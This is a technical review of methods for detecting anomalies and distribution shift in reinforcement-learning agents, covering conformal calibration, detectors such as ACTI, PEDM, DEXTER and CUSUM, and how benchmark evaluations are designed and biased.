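Even with independent data, the conformal bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer usually has just one. An unlucky set makes the threshold too low, and the same error affects every later p-value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, treats this shared dependence as the main difficulty in testing many points at once. Bates and colleagues calculated its effect on Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values. With three times as many test points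 as calibration points, a pooled test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%, which approaches 50% as the ratio of test points to calibration points grows. This matters for a monitor that scores thousands of steps against one calibration set.

Faults hidden in the supposedly normal data usually have the opposite effect because they raise the detector's threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that false alarms then become rarer than intended and the detector misses more anomalies.

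### When the data come from an agent

The ranking argument requires exchangeable data, meaning every ordering is equally probable. An agent's steps are not exchangeable, and the usual way of checking a model can hide this. *Robust Validation* (2020) points out that randomly splitting data into training and test sets artificially enforces exchangeability. In its experiments on nine regression datasets, conformal predictions often missed their target coverage after small shifts in the inputs. An engineer who shuffles an agent's transitions before setting some aside for calibration could likewise see the target false-alarm rate in validation but not in the next run.

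Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, studied systems that choose their own data. Instead of counting every score equally, they weight each one by the probability that its data point came last, given the unordered collection of all the points:

$$w_i=\mathbb P\big(Z_{n+1}=z_i \,\big|\, \{Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1}\}=\{z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}\}\big)$$

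For exchangeable data, every weight is $1/(n+1)$ and the method reduces to the ordinary count. They proved that the weighted version is valid for any joint density. But computing the weights generally requires evaluating that density for all $(n+1)!$ orderings, and the density is rarely known.

The calculation becomes manageable when a system only chooses inputs and a fixed rule connects inputs to outcomes. The fixed rule cancels out of the weights, leaving the system's selection probabilities, which its designers know. In simulated protein design, where a model repeatedly picks the next protein to measure, an approximate version of the method kept its promised coverage while standard conformal prediction lost it. But some of the method's prediction intervals were infinitely wide unless the researchers limited how far the system could shift its own data. Prinster and colleagues see a general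 dilemma here, because controlling something changes it, while statistics requires consistency.

Transitions in an MDP are harder still to handle. Each one starts in the state where the previous one ended, so if no state repeats, the transitions of a run fit together in only one order, and anyone with the unordered collection could tell which came last. The weighting would then give that transition all the weight, leaving nothing to compare it with. The resulting detector would be valid but would never have evidence for an alarm.

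Whole runs are still exchangeable if the policy and the environment stay fixed and every run starts afresh. The runs are then independent draws from $p(\tau)$, however strongly the steps within each run depend on each other. An engineer can calibrate on the highest anomaly score from each normal run. With 99 calibration runs, a new normal run has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of them. This method needs many runs because each run gives only one calibration score. With Haider and colleagues' five validation runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it could guarantee would be one in six runs. The guarantee also no longer holds once someone updates the policy.

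*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of a false alarm over monitoring of any length. The method works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at each step against the p-values being uniformly distributed. On normal data the bets are fair, so the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches $c$ dollars is at most $1/c$. Setting the alarm at 100 dollars therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm during the whole deployment to at most 1%. The method can also reweight the data to adapt to a mild change in the inputs, while still raising an alarm if the rule connecting inputs to outcomes changes. If the input is a state and an action, and the outcome is the next state, this is close to ignoring case B and flagging case A.

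But the guarantee holds only if the next observation doesn't depend on the order of the past ones, a condition that the first four versions of the paper omitted. The correction doesn't affect the paper's own experiments, because they test for shifts in otherwise independent data. A trajectory, however, violates the condition. For example, if a vehicle's last two offsets were 0 and 3, its next offset depends on which came second.

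A good dynamics model can restore much of the independence and stable distribution that the raw trajectory lacks. In the lane example, successive offsets depend on each other, but the error of the correct action-conditioned predictor is the noise $w$, which is independent at every step and has the same distribution under any steering policy. Conformal p-values computed from these errors would be valid at each step, even after the software update in case B. This guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Where the model is slightly wrong, its errors depend on the state, so successive errors become correlated, and an agent that moves into a poorly modelled region can set off false alarms without any fault.

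### ACTI: forward and backward models

A large prediction error can also mean that a normal transition was hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity with a second model that runs backwards. Their detector, ACTI, computes

$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

where $q_f$ predicts the next state and $q_r$ recovers the previous one. If a transition is equally hard in both directions, both terms are low and the difference should stay near its normal value. ACTI compares $i_t$ with its mean at the same step number in normal runs, divides the absolute deviation by the standard deviation at that step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

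Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. The tasks were LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a small version of the video game Breakout. The researchers chose the strength of each anomaly without looking at any detector's scores, and fixed their three main comparisons before seeing any results. They compared each anomalous score with the score at the same step of a normal run from the same seed. The table gives averages over all six tasks for some of the detectors.

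| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | False-positive rate when catching 95% | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | State, action, next state | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 |
| STI (ACTI without actions) | State, next state | 0.949 | 0.150 | 17.5 |
| PEDM | State, action, next state | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| Forward reconstruction error | State, action, next state | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | State, action | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27.1 |
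| Mahalanobis distance | State | 0.827 | 0.385 | 53.1 |

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen. Its lead over PEDM was widest for the weakest anomalies, at 0.923 against 0.827, and shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02 for the strongest. Forward reconstruction error, the prediction error of one ordinary network, came within 0.006 of PEDM and scored each transition about 350 times faster. PEDM's five networks and thousand samples therefore improved detection very little on this set of anomalies.

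The backward model did not help either. Mittag and colleagues built a version called ACTI-Forward, which keeps the calibration and the averaging but drops the backward model $q_r$. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than the full ACTI's, which is not a statistically significant difference, and it raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. They recommend it over the full version. One likely reason the backward model did not help is that comparing scores with the same step of normal runs already removes much of the expected difficulty. The two models also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be related.

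ACTI's advantage over PEDM probably comes from how it processes the scores. At medium anomaly strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised AUROC by 0.040, about as much as ACTI's whole lead over PEDM, which scores each transition separately. The averaging delayed alarms by four steps. Calibrating by step number raised AUROC by another 0.009 and triggered alarms 16 steps earlier, but it suits only tasks that start from a reset and follow a similar schedule each time, so it would not work for a warehouse robot that runs all day.

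### How much the actions contribute

Comparing ACTI with STI isolates the contribution of the actions, which raised AUROC by 0.010 and brought alarms forward by about six steps. The gain is statistically solid but small, which weakens the claim that a detector of changed dynamics must know what the agent did. An early pilot with one policy and a looser comparison had suggested an AUROC gain of 0.09.

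Mittag and colleagues explain the small gain by the policies, which were nearly deterministic. If the action is always $a=\pi(s)$, then

$$P^\pi(s'\mid s)=P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

and a model that receives only the state can learn the effect of the action along with everything else. The policies in the test departed from this only through 5% random actions or a little Gaussian noise. In the lane example, random steering with a variance of 1 would double the normal error variance of the state-only predictor, from 1 to 2. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance would rise by just 1%. Mittag and colleagues expect a larger gain for more random policies but did not test any.

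The choice of anomalies also mattered. Only four kinds met the conditions for inclusion in all six tasks. Three (noise, readings set to zero, and a shift in the readings) altered the recorded observations after the run had finished. The fourth, a stuck actuator, affected the agent during the run. None of the four changed the physics of the task. Each detector also monitored the same frozen policy that had produced its training data, so the tests never included a policy update like the one in case B.

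Outside the main comparison, results on whether using actions helps are mixed. In one LunarLander test, Mittag and colleagues replaced each recorded observation with one from up to ten steps earlier and left the actions unchanged. A delayed sequence of states consists of normal transitions, and detectors that examined windows of states scored about 0.51. Forward reconstruction error, which uses the actions, scored 0.69, because the actions no longer matched the states. But in a Breakout test designed to favor detectors that use actions, where a fault weakened the effect of one action, ACTI and STI both scored about 0.90.

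When the policy is fixed and nearly deterministic, most of the benefit comes from looking at pairs of successive states, so actions are not essential. STI beat the Mahalanobis distance by 0.12, although some of that gap comes from averaging and calibration. Actions matter much more if the policy may change or behaves randomly, and the operator needs them to tell whether the agent or its environment has changed.

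### Where transition scores fail

A detector of transitions misses an agent that is in unfamiliar states under normal physics, as in the displaced start. To catch such cases, Mittag and colleagues built an "occupancy" score, the Mahalanobis distance of the state and action taken together. Adding it to ACTI left AUROC practically unchanged and delayed alarms by 4.7 steps. But none of the four anomalies put an agent into unfamiliar states under normal physics, so the experiment could not show the benefit the score was designed to provide. In Mittag and colleagues' earlier *OOD-RL-Bench*, a density score for states was the best detector of a stuck actuator on LunarLander, while PEDM was best for changes to the live dynamics. A state score may therefore still be worth running alongside a dynamics model.

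Normal transitions that are hard to predict remain a problem too. When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, a small difference in timing can change the next state a lot. A single threshold has to be higher than the prediction errors at these moments, so it can miss a fault that produces moderate errors between footfalls. Predicting a variance for each transition helps only if the network learns which transitions are hard to predict.

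Partial observability makes the difficulty worse. Haider and colleagues tested PEDM only on tasks in which the agent observes the full state. If the cart's sensors reported no velocities, a one-step model would have to allow for both a resting pole and a falling one, and its predictions would be so broad that many faults would fit within them. A model with memory can infer the missing velocity from earlier observations, which is one reason Danesh and Fern included memory in RIQN. Mittag and colleagues gave every detector four successive frames of Breakout for a similar purpose. ACTI and PEDM still had their lowest scores on Breakout, at 0.909 and 0.805, though compressing the images into 128 numbers may be partly responsible.

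The record of actions can be misleading because an actuator may not do what the policy commands. Suppose a policy commands a left turn and a jammed motor turns right. If the log contains the commanded action, the dynamics model predicts a left turn, and the mismatch raises the score. If the log instead contains what the motor did, the model predicts a right turn and there is no mismatch. The fault then appears in the policy factor of the trajectory formula rather than the transition factor, because the agent appears to have chosen an odd action. Mittag and colleagues gave their detectors only the commanded actions, as ordinary logs would. A robot that also measures what its motors do can find this fault without a dynamics model by comparing the two records.

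## Detecting changes that build up over many steps

Averaging prediction errors over many steps can reveal a fault that is too small to detect reliably from one step. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the lane vehicle 0.5 units to the right at each step. The action-conditioned predictor's error normally has mean 0 and variance 1, and the wind moves the mean to 0.5. A single error separates windy steps from calm ones with an AUROC of 0.64. The average of 50 errors has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the same shift gives an AUROC of 0.99.

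The gain depends on what the detector averages. PEDM and many other transition detectors score the size of an error and ignore its direction. The wind raises the mean squared error only from 1 to 1.25, so averaging 50 squared errors gives an AUROC of about 0.79.

### Detection delay

Collecting 50 errors adds to the detection delay, and the vehicle may leave the road in the meantime. If a detector never raises an alarm, researchers usually record the time left in the run as the delay, so an average delay can mix quick alarms with missed faults.

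The delay also depends on the threshold. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM's threshold was the highest score in its held-out normal data. PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. The delay was only 12.5 steps in the ACTI tests by Mittag and colleagues, which used other tasks and anomalies and a threshold that about 5% of normal steps exceed. However, a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would have an average delay of about 19 steps, so a short delay at this threshold is not strong evidence of a good detector.

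### The CUSUM rule

A fixed window of 50 steps is slow to reveal a large fault and may be too short for a tiny one. The cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, needs no window. It keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal mean, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-\bar z)$$

Here $z_t$ is the anomaly score at step $t$ and $\bar z$ is its mean in normal operation. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. In the following run, the normal mean is 1, the threshold is 2, and a fault begins at step 5.

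| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The alarm comes at step 9, a delay of 4 steps. If normal scores sometimes reach 1.8, a threshold on single scores would have to be at least that high, and it would miss this fault. Without the reset, a long run of normal scores would build up a deficit that the fault would first have to cancel.

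If CUSUM subtracts only the mean, the total wanders in normal operation and eventually crosses any threshold. Many versions therefore subtract a little more than the mean, an extra amount called the slack. For independent Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 5, CUSUM without slack raises a false alarm after about 38 steps on average. A slack of 0.5 extends this to about 940 steps, and a fault that raises the mean by 1 still triggers an alarm after about 10 steps.

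### What the theory assumes about normal data

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules that are asymptotically optimal. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that, among rules with the same average time between false alarms, the best one has the shortest worst-case detection delay across all possible change times and all possible data before the change. CUSUM approaches this optimum as false alarms become rare.

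The standard version of the problem assumes independent observations, with one known distribution before the change and another after it. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) relaxed the independence assumption in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*. They applied CUSUM to series in which each value depends on the previous one, and their numerical results suggest that it is still close to optimal. But they assumed that the engineer knows the exact mean and correlation of the series both before and after the change.

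An agent's normal data are much less regular. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) recorded the rewards of a trained HalfCheetah agent over 10,000 normal runs of 1,000 steps each. Rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated, the strength of the correlation depended on the stage of the run, and the variance kept changing throughout the run.

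Correlation between scores causes false alarms because a high score during normal behaviour tends to be followed by others. If neighbouring scores in the Gaussian example had a correlation of 0.9, the threshold would have to rise from 5 to roughly 65 to keep false alarms an average of 940 steps apart. The detection delay would then grow from 10 steps to about 90. Setting the threshold by the average time between false alarms also does not prevent them from clustering. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) gives the example of a hospital where many false alarms at once could overwhelm the staff.

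When the variance changes during a run, more data can make detection worse. HalfCheetah's rewards are noisier late in the run, and Greenberg and Mannor found that CUSUM and two other standard tests sometimes did better with 100 steps than with one or even ten full runs. If an early reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a late reward has a standard deviation of 10, a fault that lowers both by 1 shifts the early reward by one standard deviation but shifts their sum by only 0.2 standard deviations.

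Their own test gives noisy steps less weight. It computes the weighted sum $\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}X$, where $X$ is the list of rewards, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the rewards in normal runs, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and it flags low values. They set thresholds by resampling whole normal runs instead of single steps, which preserves the correlations within each run. False alarms stayed close to the 5% target. Their tests detected every increase in the penalty for movement in three simulated tasks, usually within a few runs, while the standard tests missed most of them. The weighted sum can fail when a fault lowers most rewards but slightly raises the heavily weighted ones, as happened with a longer pendulum. The method also needs rewards after deployment, which Müller and colleagues assumed would be unavailable.

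A good dynamics model offers another way out, because its errors, unlike the raw trajectory, can meet CUSUM's assumptions about normal data.

### Noise that changes only its correlation

Nasvytis and colleagues argued that earlier benchmarks left out an important kind of fault. A smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors from one step to the next, whereas the earlier tests used independent noise or a constant change in the physics. Their own tests start with independent noise, $Y_t=\varepsilon_t$, and switch at a random step to one of two correlated forms:

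$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$$

Their illustrations use $\phi=0.95$. The noise enters in three places:

- In ARTS (autoregressive time series), the observation is a single number that consists entirely of noise, and actions have no effect.
- In ARNO (autoregressive noised observation), the noise affects only what the agent observes, a sensory anomaly. This test uses Cartpole, Acrobot and Reacher.
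- In ARNS (autoregressive noised state), the noise enters the state itself, a dynamics anomaly. This test uses Cartpole and Reacher.

In ARNO and ARNS, the agents train with independent noise of the same strength, so only the correlation in the noise is new. The three strengths reduce the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%.

Nasvytis and colleagues state that the noise stays the same size when its correlation changes. This requires smaller shocks $\varepsilon_t$ after the change, because shocks of the original size with $\phi=0.95$ would multiply the variance by about ten. The paper's formulas omit this adjustment, but PEDM's score of 0.51 on ARTS suggests that the experiments included it, since noise with ten times the variance would be easy to detect from single steps.

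With the size of the noise held constant, PEDM should do no better than chance on ARTS. The best prediction of independent noise is the same at every step. After the change, each value still has the same distribution around that prediction, so the prediction error has the same distribution too. Adding CUSUM doesn't help, because PEDM's scores are no higher on average after the change. The change can instead be detected from the product of neighbouring values, which averages 0 before the change and, with one-step correlation, 0.95 times the variance afterwards.

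### DEXTER and DEXTER+C

Nasvytis and colleagues designed the detector DEXTER for such faults. It uses the last ten states but not the agent's actions. For each state dimension, it computes a large set of time-series statistics, including peaks, medians, autocorrelations and frequency content. A separate isolation forest scores each dimension's statistics, and the anomaly score is the average of these scores.

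DEXTER+C applies the CUSUM rule, without slack, to DEXTER's scores. It estimates the normal mean from half of the held-out normal data, calculates the running total over each episode in the other half, and records each episode's highest value. The threshold is the level that only 1% of these maxima exceed. But the algorithm as printed applies the reset to zero only in operation, not when calculating the threshold. The reset can only raise the total, so the true false-alarm rate would be above 1%, and about 2% if the scores were independent.

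The table compares DEXTER with PEDM on some of the tests. The delays are for the versions with CUSUM, and a delay of about 200 means the detector almost never raised an alarm.

| Test | DEXTER AUROC | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER+C delay | PEDM+C delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS, one-step correlation | 0.89 | 0.51 | 19.8 | 200.0 |
| ARTS, two-step correlation | 0.83 | 0.50 | 28.0 | 200.0 |
| ARNO Cartpole, medium noise, one-step | 0.89 | 0.60 | 13.1 | 133.0 |
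| ARNO Reacher, medium noise, one-step | 0.91 | 0.84 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| ARNS Reacher, medium noise, one-step | 0.51 | 0.55 | 193.6 | 201.0 |
| Cartpole, severe action noise | 0.55 | 0.98 | 69.4 | 1.7 |
| Cartpole, severe external push | 0.56 | 1.00 | 200.0 | 1.1 |

DEXTER clearly outperformed the other detectors on ARTS. A CUSUM rule built from the exact formulas for both kinds of noise would need about 9 steps at a similar false-alarm rate, so DEXTER's delay of 20 steps is respectable for a detector with no information about the fault. However, ARTS is also the test least connected to reinforcement learning, since the agent's actions don't affect the data. DEXTER also had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 ARNO settings and 11 of 12 ARNS settings, but on Reacher the detectors it beat were often close to chance.

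Two statistical change detectors, both designed mainly for shifts in a mean, scored about 0.51 on Reacher. They usually raised an alarm within the first few steps of the episode, before there was anything to detect.

The order reverses on severe dynamics faults. These cause large errors immediately, and PEDM+C raised an alarm within three steps for all five types on Cartpole. But a high AUROC did not always lead to an alarm. For three severe faults on Reacher, PEDM scored at least 0.95, while PEDM+C had an average delay of more than 190 steps.

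DEXTER's results on minor faults look doubtful. On Cartpole it apparently did better on minor faults, averaging 0.75, than on severe ones, averaging 0.62. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that DEXTER suits minor faults because it needs a longer stretch of data. But according to their appendix, they report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. Haider and colleagues' isolation forest scored 0.23 for minor faults and 0.42 for severe ones on this task, because the opening steps of a normal run look unusual. Under that rule, those scores would become 0.77 and 0.58, close to DEXTER's. DEXTER also uses isolation forests, so its apparent success on minor faults may come from the opening steps. This objection does not apply to ARTS, where normal data have no opening phase.

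### DEEDEE: two statistics instead of 794

DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each dimension. In October 2025, Aljaafari and colleagues replaced them with two in a detector called DEEDEE. One is the mean of the ten-step window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

$$k_t=c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_t-x_{t-i})^2\Big)$$

where $c$ and $\sigma$ are constants that the engineer sets. The rest of the detector is the same as DEXTER.

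DEEDEE needed about 600 times less computation than DEXTER, training in 2 seconds rather than 20 minutes. Its average AUROC was about 5 points higher on ARNO (0.86 against 0.81) and 9 points higher on ARNS, with most of the gain on Reacher. On Haider and colleagues' dynamics faults, it was about 3 points worse.

Aljaafari and colleagues ask why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without measuring autocorrelation. A short calculation suggests that it can because both of its statistics respond strongly to autocorrelation. In a ten-step window of pure noise with variance 1, independent values largely cancel in the mean, which has a variance of 0.1. With a one-step correlation of 0.95, neighbouring values are similar, so they cancel much less and the variance of the mean rises to 0.85. The sum of squared differences in the second statistic falls from 18 to about 4 on average.

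The window mean alone would give an AUROC of about 0.79 on such noise. In the paper's experiments, a version of DEEDEE that used only the mean scored 0.80 in five of the six ARNO settings on Cartpole. These tests are therefore better at distinguishing detectors that use a window from those that score single steps than at showing which window statistics are best. Comparing DEXTER and DEEDEE with PEDM would be fairer if PEDM's signed errors were averaged over the same ten steps.

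In the dynamics tests on Pusher, DEXTER and DEEDEE each received the same score for the minor and severe versions of three faults: action noise, action offset and an external push. A score that stays the same when the fault becomes many times stronger probably reflects something other than the fault. Aljaafari and colleagues call for harder benchmarks that include anomalies designed to deceive a detector.

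### How long to average

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues included DEXTER in their comparison of ACTI with other detectors, though the main tests did not include correlated noise. DEXTER's average AUROC was 0.905, slightly below PEDM's, and its average delay was 46 steps. For the weakest anomalies, DEXTER scored 0.780 and PEDM 0.827, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues had mostly found DEXTER to be better on minor faults. DEXTER took a median of 18 milliseconds to score one transition, about 10,000 times as long as ACTI. At that speed, it would use most of the 20 milliseconds per step available to a robot that acts 50 times a second.

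DEXTER+C was slower still, with an average delay of 132 steps, partly because its threshold was stricter. That threshold came from the highest total in each normal run, whereas DEXTER's allowed alarms on 5% of normal steps.

Plain CUSUM did poorly in both 2026 studies. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, its average AUROC was 0.495, the lowest of the eight detectors. In the November study, it reached 0.740, with an average delay of 183 steps. It did badly even on gradual drift, which should suit it best, scoring 0.50 on LunarLander, 0.43 on Acrobot and 0.61 on Breakout. PEDM, which scores each step separately, reached 0.73, 0.89 and 0.67 on the same tests.

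The likely cause is that CUSUM, in the November version, added up how far each state coordinate was from its overall normal mean. A lander starts high and finishes on the ground, so its altitude is far from average for much of a normal flight, and the total grows even without a fault.

Accumulating scores over many steps works much better when the scores already account for the action and the stage of the run. For example, averaging ACTI's scores over 20 steps raised its AUROC on medium-strength anomalies from 0.929 to 0.969, but also raised its detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The average is less noisy, but it responds slowly because most of the scores in it at first come from before the fault.

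Averaging also groups false alarms together, so there are fewer separate ones. Suppose normal scores are independent and Gaussian, and the threshold flags 5% of steps with or without averaging. A normal run of 500 steps would then contain about 24 separate false alarms without averaging, but only 6 or 7 with a 20-step average. An operator who has to respond to each alarm might accept four more steps of delay for this, but a car that travels at 100 km/h and acts ten times a second covers about 11 metres in four steps.

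An engineer can also run a short and a long window together. Greenberg and Mannor did this on HalfCheetah with windows of 5 and 50 runs, and set the threshold so that the two together met the false-alarm target. The short window quickly detected a 30% increase in the penalty for movement, but detecting a 10% increase required the long window.

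## How to test a detector when the agent is in the loop

To test a detector of unfamiliar photographs, a researcher collects familiar and unfamiliar ones, labels them and compares their scores. The photographs stay the same whatever anyone does with them, and their order carries no information. In an agent's run, however, a real fault would have changed what the agent did, and a detector's scores can rise or fall over time even when nothing goes wrong. A labelled test set that ignores these differences can make a useless detector look good, or the reverse.

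### Edited records and live faults

Researchers produce faulty test runs in two ways. In post-hoc injection, they record a normal run and then edit the record, for example by adding noise to the observations from some step onwards. In live injection, they put the fault into the simulator while the agent is acting. Post-hoc injection is simpler, and any change in the detector's scores must come from the edit because the two runs are otherwise identical.

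Editing recorded data cannot represent a stuck actuator. In LunarLander, the agent fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none at each step. Suppose the left engine jams on. The lander starts to tip, the policy commands the right engine, nothing happens, and the lander tips further. Changing every action in the record of a normal flight to "left engine" creates a record that no real flight could produce, because the lander still descends smoothly, as it did under the original commands.

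In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues injected an actuator fault while a simulated lander was flying. The simulator sometimes ignored the policy's command and repeated an earlier action, more often at higher severity. The best detector was a kernel density score for single states, with an AUROC of 0.919, because the lander soon reached states that were rare in normal flights. If the actions had instead been edited in recorded flights, the states would not have changed, and the same detector would have scored exactly 0.5. Mittag and colleagues caution that the detector responded to the fault's consequences and did not diagnose the actuator.

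A sensor fault must also be injected live if the agent relies on the sensor. When Haider and colleagues gave a LunarLander agent noisy readings to act on, its average reward fell from 222 to −129. If they had instead added the same noise to the record afterward, the lander would still have landed safely. *OOD-RL-Bench* edits the record for all its sensor faults, which is accurate only if the fault affects the monitor's copy of the readings but not the agent's.

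The difference can be large for delayed observations. Suppose the lane vehicle receives each offset three steps late and still corrects half of it. It steers left when it has already moved left, and its swings grow by 2% to 3% per step until it leaves the road. If the delay were instead added to a recording of a healthy run, the recording would contain the same ordinary offsets, three steps late, and a detector that checks single states would score 0.5. Delayed observations were among the hardest anomalies in *OOD-RL-Bench*, and post-hoc injection may be part of the reason.

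### Scores that drift during a normal run

Haider et al. and Nasvytis et al. labelled the steps before a fault as normal and the later steps of the same run as anomalous, which confuses the effect of the fault with the effect of time. On Cartpole, the opening states were unusual but labelled normal, and this pushed some AUROCs below 0.5. A score that rises during a run regardless of the fault raises the AUROC, and a dynamics model's errors may well rise this way as a lander approaches the ground.

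The following scores are invented. The first run is normal, and in the second a fault adds 0.5 to each score from step 4 onward.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Faulty run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Comparing steps 4 to 6 of the faulty run with its steps 1 to 3 gives a perfect AUROC of 1, but this doesn't show that the detector found the fault. The normal run also gives an AUROC of 1 if its last three steps are labeled anomalous.

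Mittag and colleagues ran this check on real detectors. They took fault-free LunarLander runs of 500 steps and labelled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous. Lyapunov divergence, a detector that estimates how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate, reached an AUROC of 0.812 with no fault present. PEDM and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The kernel density score fell during normal runs, giving an AUROC of 0.376, so the usual labelling would make this detector look worse than it is.

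Their remedy is a matched-time comparison. For each faulty run, they simulate a normal run from the same seed and compare the two sets of scores over the same steps. In the example, this means comparing the faulty scores 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 with the normal scores 4, 5 and 6. The faulty score is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A fault with no effect would correctly get 0.5. On the benchmark's anomalies, the average AUROC for Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 with the usual labelling to 0.539 with matched times, which is little better than guessing. The average for PEDM fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

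Matching removes the bias but not all the noise that drift causes. In the example, the fault raises every score by the same amount, so a detector that subtracted the normal score at each step would separate the two runs perfectly. This may explain why calibrating ACTI's scores by step number still raised its matched-time AUROC.

A simpler correction would subtract a detector's AUROC on the fault-free test from its measured AUROC and add 0.5. Mittag and colleagues report this only as a diagnostic, which is reasonable because a detector with a fault-free AUROC of 0.68 could never score above 0.82 after the correction, even if it separated faulty steps perfectly. PEDM would score between 0.75 and 0.80, well below its matched-time result.

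In their November 2026 study of ACTI, Mittag and colleagues repeated the fault-free test on six tasks. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, separated early steps from late ones. Ensemble disagreement, which had drifted in July, did not drift this time, so drift depends on the task as well as the detector.

They also checked that matching had not removed the real signal. They divided each faulty run and its normal twin into blocks of 25 steps, randomly swapped the labels "faulty" and "normal" within blocks, and recomputed the AUROC a thousand times. All fifteen detectors scored significantly higher with the true labels. In another check, which is easy to copy, they injected a fault with severity zero and confirmed that it reproduced the normal run exactly.

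### Results by anomaly in OOD-RL-Bench

In the July benchmark, Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of one trained LunarLander policy. They tested nine anomalies with 20 runs each, and every anomaly began at step 166. For each anomaly, the table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC and its average delay out of a possible 334 steps. The "window statistics" detector summarises recent observations by quantities such as their mean and spread.

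| Anomaly | Injection | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Post hoc | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Post hoc | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings set to zero | Post hoc | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shifted and spread out | Post hoc | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | Post hoc | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
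| Scaled dynamics | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Stuck actuator | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Dynamics changed under one action | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Four of the five edited anomalies are almost perfectly detectable, but none of the live anomalies are. A benchmark mostly of edited sensor faults would therefore make the problem look nearly solved. Results on the easy anomalies are also a poor guide to choosing a detector for the hard ones, since window statistics led on three easy anomalies and no hard ones.

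The last anomaly in the table changes the lander's motion only when the policy fires the main engine. In principle it should suit a detector that uses actions, and PEDM did come first, but with only 0.636. Part of the difficulty is in the labels. Every step after the onset counts as anomalous, including steps on which the main engine is off and the physics is normal. Suppose the fault affects a share $f$ of those steps, and a detector recognises all the affected steps perfectly but is at chance on the others. Its AUROC is then

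$$f+\tfrac12(1-f)=\tfrac12(1+f)$$

If the main engine fired on 27% of steps, a perfect detector of altered transitions would score about 0.635. Mittag and colleagues do not report how often it fired, so PEDM's result may have been close to the limit for a score of this kind or far below it. Averaging over recent steps can raise the limit, because most windows would include at least one altered transition. In the November study, ACTI, which averages over 20 steps, scored 0.89 on a similar fault in Breakout, while PEDM scored 0.60.

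### When the metrics disagree

PEDM had the highest AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench* but also the longest average delay of the eight detectors, 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest normal score, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile, so the differences in delay partly reflect the different thresholds.

If the held-out data contained 1,500 independent scores, about one new normal step in 1,500 would exceed the highest of them. About one in 20 would exceed the 95th percentile, so a threshold there would raise 75 times as many false alarms. In the November study, PEDM used a 95th-percentile threshold and had a much shorter delay, about 12 steps. The tasks and anomalies also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

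On scaled dynamics, an operator would have been better off with window statistics than with PEDM. Window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC (0.899 versus 0.927), but they raised an alarm after 27 steps on average, compared with 297 for PEDM.

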